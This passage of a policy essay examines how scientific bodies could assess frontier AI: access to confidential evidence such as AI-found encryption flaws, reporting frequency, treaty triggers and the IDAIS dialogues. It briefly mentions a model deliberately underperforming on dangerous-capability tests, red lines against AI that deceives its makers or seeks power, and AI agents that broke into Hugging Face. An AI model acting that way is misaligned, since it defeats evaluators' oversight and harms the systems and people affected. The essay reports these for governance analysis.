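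Seismometers can detect explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but AI development gives off much weaker signals. Ho and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect large training runs because such runs need so much computing power, but this would not reveal what the finished model can do. Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models unless companies grant them early access, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

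The three methods work better together, because companies will probably volunteer more information if a regulator could otherwise demand it. Jackson and colleagues' workshop also discussed protecting people who report a danger before anyone has fixed it, since companies may hide problems if disclosure exposes them to lawsuits. In aviation, pilots and others were reluctant to report mistakes to the regulator that could punish them, so since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. A body for AI could play NASA's role only if it never helped punish a company that came forward.

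### Evidence that nobody can publish

In December 2026 the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but not which encryption was affected. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the flaws separately while testing unreleased models. They reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The companies will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

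Secrecy seems right here, because a full account would help attackers before organisations had replaced the weak systems. The table shows that Anthropic had also been more open about its earlier findings, which did not threaten any systems in use.

| Date in 2026 | What the AI models found | Risk to systems in use | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES | None at present | A description of both attacks |
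| November | A quantum attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, meant to withstand quantum computers | Far beyond practical reach | The mathematics, with an assessment by outside cryptographers |
| December | Weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet | No immediate threat, according to the companies | A statement that names no algorithm |

The July entry comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and the November one from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of outside cryptographers. Some members saw the lattice results two weeks before the group published its assessment, which concluded that people should keep moving to the new encryption standards. The assessment lists no individual names, so readers can't check the members' ties to the companies, but the group did check the work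 before the public had to rely on it.

The December findings had no public review of this kind, and official warnings soon appeared to conflict. On 2 December three federal agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, published its own notice of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

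The two notices may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. But everyone who had seen the evidence had an interest in how the public understood it. The companies sell AI and want to look capable and responsible, while the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. An independent group that had seen the findings could have said whether ordinary users needed to do anything before 2027, without naming the algorithm.

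People would have some reason to believe such a group if it did the following:

- Its members would examine the original evidence, not a summary by its owner. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments relied on secret intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist, and the public had seen only their versions of it.
- It would name the members who saw the evidence, and state what kind of evidence it was and what they could not examine.
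- It would set a test that only a real discovery could pass. For a flaw in encryption, members could create their own locked message and ask the company to open it. Success would show that the flaw was real without showing how the attack works. For an attack that is not yet practical at full strength, they could use a shorter key.
- It would seal its full report and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that reveals practically nothing about the contents. When the secret no longer mattered, the group would release the report, and anyone could check that nobody had altered it. A group that expects people to check its work later has a good reason to be honest now.

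A sealed report could stay secret for years, because many organisations are slow to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally planned.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested another compromise, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail. The public would see the main conclusions and perhaps the structure of the reasoning, while trusted technical bodies would also see sensitive numbers. Assumptions in that structure can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a cyberattack takes four steps and an AI model gives a novice a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If the model's skills go together, so that a novice who completes one step completes them all, it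 succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A body could publish which of these it assumed, and outsiders could challenge the assumption without learning anything useful for an attack.

An international body would still be unable to see some evidence, because a government that regards a finding as a weapon will not show it to a panel whose members come from rival states. National bodies would probably have to examine that evidence, and the international body could report only whether several of them had independently reached the same view.

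### Three proposals

All three main proposals for a scientific body on AI borrow from the IPCC, and each would avoid some weaknesses of earlier bodies and repeat others.

| Proposal | Weaknesses it would fix | Weaknesses it would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | The Bulletin's and Pugwash's lack of an official mandate | The IPCC's exposure to governments |
| Consensus process at NeurIPS (Bommasani) | The IPCC's government veto | Pugwash's early dependence on a donor with strong views |
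| Assessment body that compares risk models (Jackson and colleagues) | The Doomsday Clock's lack of a method | The Clock's reliance on numbers that nobody can check against events |

Ho and colleagues proposed their commission before the Bletchley summit. Governments would create it, and experts would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, with a clear buffer between the experts and officials representing their states. Because research on the risks was thin, the commission would also hold workshops, publish research agendas and agree on common terms. The IPCC has never had to do as much to build its field. The UN Panel is now close to this design, but it has no comparable written buffer because the resolution leaves the panel's working rules largely unsettled.

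The paper does not explain how the commission would get evidence from companies, and it leaves the problem of access to models to a separate research project. It also raises two doubts about its own idea. A commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and AI might move too fast for such a formal body.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants NeurIPS to try cheap pilots first. A working group would meet all year, a conference track would collect work that tests where scientists agree, and organisers would hold debates and survey researchers before and after them. He would start with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which safety tests are reliable and whether a law should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An American executive order set such a threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Surveys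 are useful because they measure disagreement that a negotiated text would hide.

Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage industry influence as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is weak because the conference can replace a reviewer who works with a paper's author, but thousands of people at NeurIPS work for companies that have a stake in the same laws. A survey could at least report industry and academic answers separately. The conference would also have no more right to confidential evidence than any other outsider.

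The proposal from Jackson and colleagues has the most detail on evidence. Developers would produce basic risk models, and independent evaluators would challenge them. No organisation would both work for a developer and audit it. A body like the IPCC, protected from commercial and political pressure, would then compare the results. The participants admired the IPCC's structure but noted that governments had pressed it towards cautious estimates, and they expected AI companies to do the same to the new body. They did not work out how to protect it from that pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation.

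The body's risk estimates would also need caution. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but there has been no AI catastrophe to check a model against. Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers use AI models in their place. This is partly circular, because the model may have the same faults that the body is trying to assess. The company that built the model may also have an interest in the result. Still, if the body published its assumptions, its estimates would be easier to criticise than the Doomsday Clock's setting.

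None of the three proposals includes a legal right to inspect a company. Only a government can grant that right, and the American and Chinese governments are best placed to do so because companies in their countries build most of the leading models.

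## How could such a body's findings reach decisions in time?

A body for frontier AI would probably have to publish every few months, because a yearly report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared. Even then, its findings might have little effect unless governments had agreed in advance how to respond to them.

The UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" is that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. When Guterres launched the preliminary report, he told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). That advice is easiest to follow for measures that a government can undo. If officials delay a model's release by three months and the danger proves imaginary, the company loses some sales. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, nobody can take them back if the danger proves real. Governments can therefore reasonably accept weaker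 evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

### How often would it have to report?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study of certain software tasks. It found that the length of the tasks leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) describes this as a doubling of task complexity, which is less precise, because a long task can be simple and a short one hard.

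If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t/d* over *t* months. A four-month doubling time gives three doublings a year, or 8 times the length, while a seven-month doubling time gives about 1.7 doublings, or 3.3 times the length.

| Time between reports | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
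| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 4 years, the longest gap between reviews under the Montreal Protocol | 116 times | 4,096 times |
| 6.5 years, a typical IPCC cycle | about 2,300 times | about 740,000 times |

The table assumes a constant doubling time, which is doubtful, because in the Panel's chart it falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. The last row is not a credible forecast. It implies that a system that can do a one-day task today would be able to do tasks that take nine working years at the slower rate, or about 3,000 at the faster one, and nobody would know how to test that. The first two rows are more reliable, but even they cover only software work, and the ability to do longer tasks does not translate directly into more danger.

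The gap between reports also understates the problem, because a report's evidence is already old when it comes out. If the UN Panel took three months to write every yearly report, as it did for its first, its newest evidence would be 15 months old just before the next report appeared, and task length would have grown between 4 and 13 times in that period. To keep its evidence no more than one doubling out of date, even at the faster rate, a body would have to publish every quarter and write each report in a month.

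Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, show how quickly a published figure goes out of date. In late 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, put the best score at about 25 per cent. The UN Panel put it at 45 per cent in July 2026. In November Anthropic announced a model that scored 74 per cent, although the comparison is rough because that model could use tools.

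Forty experts can't agree on a full review of AI every quarter, but they don't need to, because not all the evidence changes that quickly. Evidence on jobs, schools and the effects of laws builds up slowly, so a yearly report is often enough. Evidence on what models can do needs a short quarterly update built around a few fixed measurements. Incidents need a separate brief within weeks, faster than the UN Panel managed in September 2026. Quick publications get less review, so they should stick to measurements and established facts and leave contested judgements to the yearly report.

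### Tying findings to decisions

Neither the UN Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has a formal link to any decision, so their scientists depend on persuasion and good timing. The timing is awkward because the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, comes ten months after the first. If the Panel's figures hold, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow 2.7 to 5.7 times in that period. Governments may also attend for reasons other than safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before the first dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

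A scheduled treaty review, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, at least guarantees that governments will look at the evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for AI treaties that would work this way. In one of them, governments would meet at least once a year to revise a limit on the computation that developers may use in training. Other researchers think such limits may need revising every couple of months. Diplomats can't renegotiate a treaty that often, so the treaty would have to delegate the changes to officials, as the EU AI Act does with its own threshold.

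With a trigger, governments agree beforehand that a certain measurement will set off a certain response. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of this kind, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty:

1. Any model whose training uses more than an agreed amount of computation comes under strict oversight.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and the way the developer is run.
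3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, they can pause development.

The main advantage of agreeing on a rule in advance is that governments argue about it before they know whose model will break it. Computation is also a convenient first filter because officials can measure it and only a few suppliers make the necessary chips.

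However, a fixed limit on computation goes out of date. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model to a third each year. A model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations when governments signed the treaty would need only 10²⁵ two years later, and could fall below a limit meant to cover it. The proposed starting limits also vary 10,000-fold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Bengio and colleagues point out that the advances of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

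The decision to pause would rest on tests of the model, which are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests first identifying results that would plainly justify a pause, such as novices succeeding in a trial with the model's help, and then designing practical tests based on them.

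Other researchers would reverse the burden of proof and make developers show that a model is safe. This addresses the evidence dilemma, because missing evidence then delays the model instead of the regulation. But if no test can yet certify safety, a strict version would stop every model above the limit. Some supporters would welcome that, but a government that wants its own companies to lead is unlikely to agree to it.

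AI companies already take some precautions without proof of danger. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because of the information the models could give about biological and chemical weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. A treaty could allow mild responses, such as limiting who may use a model, when danger cannot be ruled out, and require stronger evidence for a pause. The companies set their own thresholds, and the UN Panel notes that no outsider verifies them.

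A threshold based on a dangerous ability would track the risk better than one based on computation. In April 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in London proposed such a threshold for hacking. Governments and developers would agree on a level of ability that triggers testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The group wanted "a legal compact", not just voluntary promises, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so computation would still be useful for choosing which models to test.

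Any trigger also needs an authority that can act on it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025) describes China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes as a network that represents the country abroad and advises the government. In mid-2025 it did not seem set up to test models independently, let alone stop one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has a mature system for governing frontier AI as a matter of national security. A treaty that lets institutes pause development would first have to create that power in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

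A more modest option is to require the government to answer the body's findings. Britain's Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on the government's progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October. In the United States, the Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to recommendations from the agency that investigates transport accidents. Ministers can reject the advice, but they have to say so in writing. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in 90 days, so an answer within that time would still concern roughly the same technology.

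The EU's Scientific Panel has a weaker version, because the AI Act allows the Commission to investigate after a formal warning but does not require it to. The UN Panel has nothing similar. The General Assembly could ask governments to state within 90 days which findings they accept and what they plan to do, perhaps when it next reviews UN digital policy. The Assembly can't force them to reply, but it can publish a list of those that don't.

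### Would governments try to control the findings?

The usual objection to a formal tie is that governments will interfere more with a finding if it commits them to something burdensome. The IPCC's dates became so contentious partly because its reports feed into the Paris Agreement's stocktake. Argentina is a more direct example. In 2007, when payments on some government bonds depended on the official inflation rate, the government removed the person in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards the official rate was far below private estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data.

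But many other governments link bonds and pensions to inflation without falsifying the figures. They publish the method in advance and protect statisticians by law. Outsiders can also collect prices themselves, which is how Argentina's figures lost their credibility. An AI body could copy these safeguards. Scientists would run the tests, officials would decide how to respond, and at least one other group would repeat the important tests. Governments also acted on the ozone panels' reports without editing them, though the ozone problem was easier.

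Companies would be harder to keep out than governments, because they control the models. If a test result could delay a product, its developer would have a motive to make the model do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The UN Panel notes that people could instruct a model to do this, or that a model might do it on its own. Testers would need to see how a model was trained as well as its answers.

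A duty to answer creates less temptation than a trigger because it requires a government to do little more than write a reply, so it seems the better place for a new body to start. Triggers make sense later, first for hacking, because testers can check whether a model broke into a system.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The London meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series that Bengio started in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series. At each meeting, scientists and governance experts talk for two to four days and sign a joint statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on the published statement.

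| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that autonomously copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on AI emergencies, safety guarantees for advanced systems, research on verification |
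| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety checks by developers, red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Thresholds for hacking ability, controls on access to dangerous models, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The requests have become more specific, and the participants in London added a prediction that outsiders can check. They expected that within a year people with very limited means would have some of the hacking abilities that only states had before.

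The dialogues have access to decision-makers, at least in China. The organisers report that participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and that those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been politeness. In Venice the participants met policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no comparable session with senior American officials.

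*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), says that scientists' statements from Ditchley Park and Beijing informed official negotiations. Establishing this would require identifying a specific negotiation and, ideally, a clause that came from the scientists.

The most interesting possible effect of the dialogues is China's safety institute, which appeared in public in February 2025. Yao, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, all took part in the dialogues and helped to build the institute. But Singer and colleagues trace it mainly to the Bletchley summit and the British and American institutes founded around the same time, and think Beijing backed it largely to gain a seat in international talks. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Communist Party promised a system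 for supervising AI safety, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms.

Some of the Chinese participants were also worried about AI before the dialogues began. In 2021 an official advisory group under Xue published principles calling for humans to keep control of AI. At Pugwash, American scientists had to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defence was dangerous, whereas the AI scientists already largely agree with each other, and their harder task is to convince governments. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy likewise argues that experts have already discussed many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacle is now political.

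Unofficial talks may still help to prepare official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls the Biden administration's only formal AI talks with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Presidents Trump and Xi have since agreed to resume the talks. Hass and David Edelman, another former official, have spent seven years in an unofficial "Track II" dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. Edelman says the advantage of such talks is that governments can explore ideas with "total deniability". That deniability will also make any influence the talks have hard for historians to trace.

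### One body or several?

A single institution could in theory assess the evidence, warn the public and carry private messages between rivals, which would save money and make good use of the few people who understand frontier AI. But it would have to publish the evidence and methods behind its assessments while keeping what rivals told it secret. A Chinese engineer who described a dangerous failure in confidence would worry that the next report might include it.

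Campaigning also conflicts with assessment. Once a body campaigns for something, its opponents can treat its findings as part of the campaign, as critics of the Doomsday Clock do. IPPNW combined campaigning with private contact, which let critics portray the whole organisation as a Soviet tool.

IDAIS already mixes private meetings with public appeals, and some of its members also work on the scientific assessments. Bengio signed the London statement requesting a legal compact less than three months before the UN Panel he co-chairs published a report that was supposed to avoid prescribing policy. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who signed several of the dialogues' statements, contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. Such overlap is partly unavoidable in a small field, and it means that people who write the assessments know their counterparts in the rival country. Rabinowitch worked for both the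 Bulletin and Pugwash but kept the two institutions apart.

The assessment body and the private dialogue should therefore be separate institutions, though they can share members. Sharing a chair is riskier, as Bengio's double role shows. The assessors could have a narrow duty to warn the public when a measurement passes a level they published in advance, and other groups could campaign about what to do.

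None of these bodies works fast enough to help during an incident. The Tsinghua commentary cites reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If a similar incident crosses a border, engineers and officials will need to reach each other within hours. They will need a standing line of communication between governments. Scientists can recommend one, but they can't run it.
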